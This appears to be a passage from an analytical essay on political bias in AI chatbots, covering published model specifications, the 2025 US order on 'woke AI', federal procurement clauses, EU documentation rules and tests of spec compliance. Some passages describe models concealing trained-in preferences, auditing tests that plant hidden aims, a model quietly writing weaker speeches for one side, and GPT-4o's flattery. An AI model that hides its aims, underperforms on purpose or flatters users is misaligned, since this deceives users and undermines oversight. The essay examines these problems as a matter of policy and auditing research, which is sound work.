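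The instruction covers up a tendency without removing it, as did the words OpenAI added to DALL-E 2 requests. But users see only the answers, so if the instruction really makes an answer more balanced, the reader is better off whatever the model would have written otherwise. The ratings can't show whether the answers had become more balanced or only more guarded. Someone who wanted a clear recommendation might also find an ambivalent answer worse.

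The study also doesn't show whether anyone intended the slant. It could have come from the training data, the raters' views or a decision by staff, and participants couldn't have told which from the answers. OpenAI had said in 2023 that political biases were bugs, which would make its models' slant an unintended bias that it hadn't removed. Users can doubt that, but participants' ratings can't show that the slant was deliberate.

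### Searching for a preference that someone trained in

The dialect and word-association studies are good evidence that a bias can survive training meant to remove it, but weak evidence that developers train models to conceal their own preferences. A company that had chosen a preference would presumably have written instructions for raters, picked training examples and tested the result, but outsiders can't see most of that. They also can't infer intent from behaviour alone, because two models could behave identically even if only one developer had intended it.

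Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 is the clearest deliberate case so far, though no test of the model's answers could have shown that it was intentional. The Chinese models are an intermediate case because a published law makes intent likely, but researchers still can't tell which official-sounding answers a developer deliberately trained into a model and which came from its training data.

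Researchers can test whether outsiders could detect a concealed preference by training a model to pursue an aim without revealing it, then giving the model to auditors who don't know the aim. Unlike an auditor of a commercial chatbot, the researchers know the aim and can check whether the auditors found it. *AuditBench* (2026) takes this general approach to evaluate auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

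Even a successful audit of this sort would show only that the method can find a concealed aim under test conditions. A commercial developer might train a model to have a subtler bias, such as writing slightly weaker speeches for one side of the immigration debate, and might not give auditors access to the model's weights or training data. If auditors find nothing, the result is also hard to interpret unless they know how often their methods miss. If a method finds 60% of planted preferences, and an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a commercial model has one, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to about 9%, even if the method never produces false positives.

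## 2024 to 2026: Publishing the rules, and governments that require it

Auditors would have less to search for if developers wrote down how they want their models to behave. Some developers now do, and since July 2025 the US government has been pressing the companies that sell to it for similar documents. People can learn a developer's aim from a written rule instead of inferring it from a refusal or a stray word on a sign. But they have to find and read the rule, and the model has to follow it.

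### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI released only part of its rater guidelines in 2023. It published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced one major revision and promised users "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions".

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec is from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, so the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, companies that build on its models give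 instructions within those limits, and users give theirs within whatever room is left.

OpenAI also deleted most of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks the right style depends on each user's language, culture and preferences. It lists the changes on GitHub, so readers can follow them much as they can follow xAI's edits to Grok's prompt. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

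CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* likens the new Spec to Anthropic's "constitution", a written set of principles that guides Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and some of the character traits it trains Claude to have. A system prompt is better evidence than a list of aims because the model receives it in every conversation, but these prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps.

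### A contested rule from each company

One of the firmer rules in OpenAI's new Spec is that the model should answer questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want it.

OpenAI has decided that a socialist who asks ChatGPT about a tax proposal should get roughly the same answer as a conservative, unless she asks for something else. This is a value choice, and a reasonable person could disagree with it. Someone who has told ChatGPT many times that she is a socialist might want it to remember this when it answers. The decision is easy to understand after GPT-4o's flattery in 2025.

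The rule is harder to apply when it overlaps with others. In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that he once said he likes predictable hours, as long as it shows this assumption and lets him correct it. If a user who has mentioned that he campaigns against immigration asks what he should know before a debate, the model could treat his politics as useful context or as a perspective he hasn't asked for. Similarly, if he writes "illegal aliens" and the model does too, it may be adapting its style, as OpenAI now wants, or taking his side.

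The model's training and judgment have to settle cases like these. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle difficult cases.

Under a contested Anthropic rule, Claude generally shares its opinions, but not on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration. The case for the rule is that one chatbot talks to an enormous number of people, and that a doctor or bank clerk wouldn't normally volunteer a view on abortion either. The case against it is that a model can decline to state an opinion and still lean to one side in how it frames an answer, in which case users would be better off if it admitted the lean.

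The phrase "such as" leaves unclear which other subjects the trait covers. Rent control isn't among the three listed, and it is both a political dispute and a question on which economists have evidence. The published trait doesn't settle whether Claude should answer if someone asks whether rent control is a good idea. That depends on which answers Anthropic rewarded in training, which readers can't learn from the trait.

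Neither rule specifies how good the speech against immigration has to be. Under OpenAI's rule, a request for such a speech counts as an explicit request for a perspective, so the model can write from that side. But the model could write a slightly weak speech without obviously breaking the rule.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which governs the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with three examples of what he wanted to stop. One AI model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to make them for other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

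The first example is clearly about Gemini, although the order doesn't name it. So a guardrail that failed in public in February 2024 helped to justify a federal purchasing rule 17 months later. The order attributes the pictures to a model that "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). It therefore treats the pictures as evidence of Google's aims, although Google said its policy shouldn't have applied to those requests.

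Agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models should be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

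The last condition turns part of the neutrality rule into a disclosure rule, because a developer can build in a judgment if users can easily see that it has done so. That sentence of the order also covers only what developers do "intentionally", so a leftover bias like GPT-4's prejudice against African American English would not break it.

### What vendors disclose and what they can withhold

Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or similar documents. The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It requires agencies to ask for at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources for users, and a way to report bad answers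 every time they buy a language model. Agencies can ask for more if they think a particular use, such as a chatbot that serves the public, requires it.

| What the agency might want to know | Minimum request | Extra request |
|---|---|---|
| How the company trained the model | Often a summary in a model card | Steps that affect accuracy, work done abroad, and changes made to satisfy other governments |
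| The system prompt | Not required | The instructions, especially for uncertain or disputed questions |
| Filters | Not required | The types of output they block |
| Measured bias | Whatever scores the card includes | Results and methods, for example from paired prompts on political topics |
| Model weights | Not required | Agencies should avoid asking where practicable |

The paired-prompt test went from screenshots on X to federal purchasing guidance in less than three years. But the guidance lists system prompts only as an optional disclosure, so an agency could buy a chatbot without seeing a hidden instruction like the one that told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

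Neither list includes prompt rewriting, which probably led to Gemini's images of popes. An agency could still ask about it because the optional list only gives examples, but its officials would need to know that the method exists.

Vendors send these documents to the agency. Trump's exception covers judgments that the end user can readily find out about, but a system prompt in a contracting officer's files doesn't help the clerk who uses the chatbot or the citizen who asks it a question. Some companies also publish these documents, but Vought's guidance doesn't require it.

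### What agencies had done by late 2026

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued an instruction applying the two principles. On 8 May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) provided a contract clause that goes well beyond the minimum.

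Under that clause, a contractor has to test for ideological bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and summarise the results if the government asks. It must also describe, on request, any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. If the government finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't comply in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, because officials found research work too complicated to cover straight away.

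The clause also bars the model from favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly requests a perspective. OpenAI's October Spec contains nearly the same rule.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, revised its AI contract clause more than once. It released a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised version in June. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) dates the version now in use to 28 September, and that version took effect for new solicitations on 19 October. GSA hasn't finished its formal rulemaking.

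The September version mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. The contractor also has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

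The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, more than seven months after the deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the guidance consists mainly of templates that officials can adapt to each purchase. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes a provision that gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules.

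A formal notice about a single output, like a viral screenshot, may be based on a fluke. The Energy Department's clause is more carefully worded because it refers to systematic bias and to repeated or systemic inaccuracy.

### Who decides what is neutral?

Supporters of the order start from the government's position as a buyer. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from biased outputs. The argument has some force, because a tax office that answers letters with a chatbot can't take sides the way a newspaper can. It has to serve people who voted for either party. Vought's guidance also asks vendors to measure political bias, as the Washington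 Examiner reported in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, and those measurements are useful to a buyer of any politics.

Critics object mainly to the definitions. In comments on GSA's June draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups argued that it did not explain how to implement or measure concepts such as "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" (EPIC, 2026). The government could also use its own benchmarks to judge compliance, so an administration could fail whichever models it disliked, and companies might change their products to avoid this. If a company sells the same model to the public, the public gets those changes too.

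The order's definition of DEI shows how hard this is. It covers both discrimination based on race and the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a developer retrained its model to stop rating speakers of African American English as less intelligent, then under this definition an official could see the change as either removing racial discrimination or building in the concept of unconscious bias.

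It also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Taken literally, that would settle how many women should appear in 100 pictures of a doctor, because aiming for any number other than the uncorrected model's output requires some manipulation. The order would then favour whatever mix of pictures people happened to put online, which is hard to call neutral. Vought's guidance quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and the Energy Department's clause omits them too.

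Leaving out DEI creates a different problem. The Energy Department wants models that disfavour no viewpoint and also give accurate answers, but a model can't do both when asked whether the 2020 election was stolen. The department's clause doesn't rank the two principles, though most officials would presumably put accuracy first.

GSA's retreat suggests the critics had a point. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation agreed that the government should test for bias, but didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried officials could label something ideological and then refuse to work with the company. Lyskawa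 (2026) writes in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that broad wording at the Pentagon could also deter smaller contractors and lead officials to apply the rules unevenly.

Hickok (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Vought's guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms can be right, since a vendor could evaluate itself against a vague standard for years until an official with a grudge applied that standard strictly.

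The disclosure part of the order is much easier to defend than the neutrality part. A developer can publish a system prompt without defining neutrality, and readers of any politics can judge it for themselves. The list of dogmas is less durable, because a later president could replace DEI with another ideology and leave the rest of the order unchanged. Supporters of the current wording should consider whether they would accept that.

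### European documents that the public mostly can't read

The European Union's AI Act also relies on documentation, but mainly for regulators. Under Article 53 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what it designed the model to optimise. Regulators can ask to see this documentation. The provider must also give companies that build on the model separate information about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content used for training.

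A decision to reward milder political speeches would presumably belong in the technical documentation, since it affects what the model optimises for. A regulator could find it there, but a user who suspected that their speech was weak could not. Article 53 doesn't require political neutrality, so the EU doesn't have to define it, and a provider could meet the documentation requirement with a slanted model.

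| Document | What it could reveal | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | How OpenAI wants its models to behave | Anyone |
| System prompts for Anthropic's Claude apps | Instructions that Claude reads in those apps | Anyone |
| Minimum documents for a US federal purchase | Intended uses, known risks, some test scores | The agency, and the public if the company publishes them |
| Extra documents for a US federal purchase | System prompts, filters, bias tests | The agency that asks for them |
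| EU technical documentation | Design choices and training methods | Regulators, on request |
| EU training summary | Where the training data came from | Anyone |

Even the public documents reach fewer people than refusals do, because users who get a subtly guarded answer will look for a rule in the Spec only if they suspect one exists.

### Do models follow their published rules?

*SpecEval* is the most direct test of whether models follow their developers' published statements. Its researchers built an automated system that turned those statements into 2,360 test prompts and used other models to judge whether each answer complied. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on statements about avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions, two of the areas users had complained about most in 2023.

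The judges' mistakes affect these figures. Suppose a model complies 95% of the time, and the judge misclassifies 10% of compliant answers and 10% of noncompliant ones. The measured rate would be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, which is 14 points short of full compliance when the real shortfall is five. Random errors like this make a mostly compliant model look worse than it is. A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots would make the model look better, because it would pass answers that a person would fail.

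Compliance also depends on how precise the rules are. A tester can easily check whether a model supplied a business plan without a lecture, but judges could argue at length about whether an answer showed enough "care". OpenAI's October revision put more weight on values and removed many specific instructions about style. This may well produce better answers, but it also leaves outsiders with fewer rules that a model can clearly break. Where a rule is open to interpretation, training has to settle how the model applies it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested the specifications themselves and found differences in character between models.

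A high compliance score also doesn't mean the rule is good. A Chinese model that always followed the official line on Taiwan would comply almost perfectly with the government's published requirements.

Publishing a rule lets people argue about its content. When ChatGPT refused to praise Trump, its critics and OpenAI spent weeks disagreeing about whether a rule against praising him existed. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's current rule on perspectives can argue directly that a chatbot should take a user's known politics into account. OpenAI has asked for comments on the values in the new Spec, but it will decide what to do with them, as with its earlier promises of public influence.

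But a published rule can also mislead people who take it as a description of how the model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models didn't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and that it was still exploring ways to train them on it. A user who has read that ChatGPT answers objectively may trust a slanted answer more than one who hasn't. ChatGPT's old claim to have no political opinions could mislead users in much the same way.
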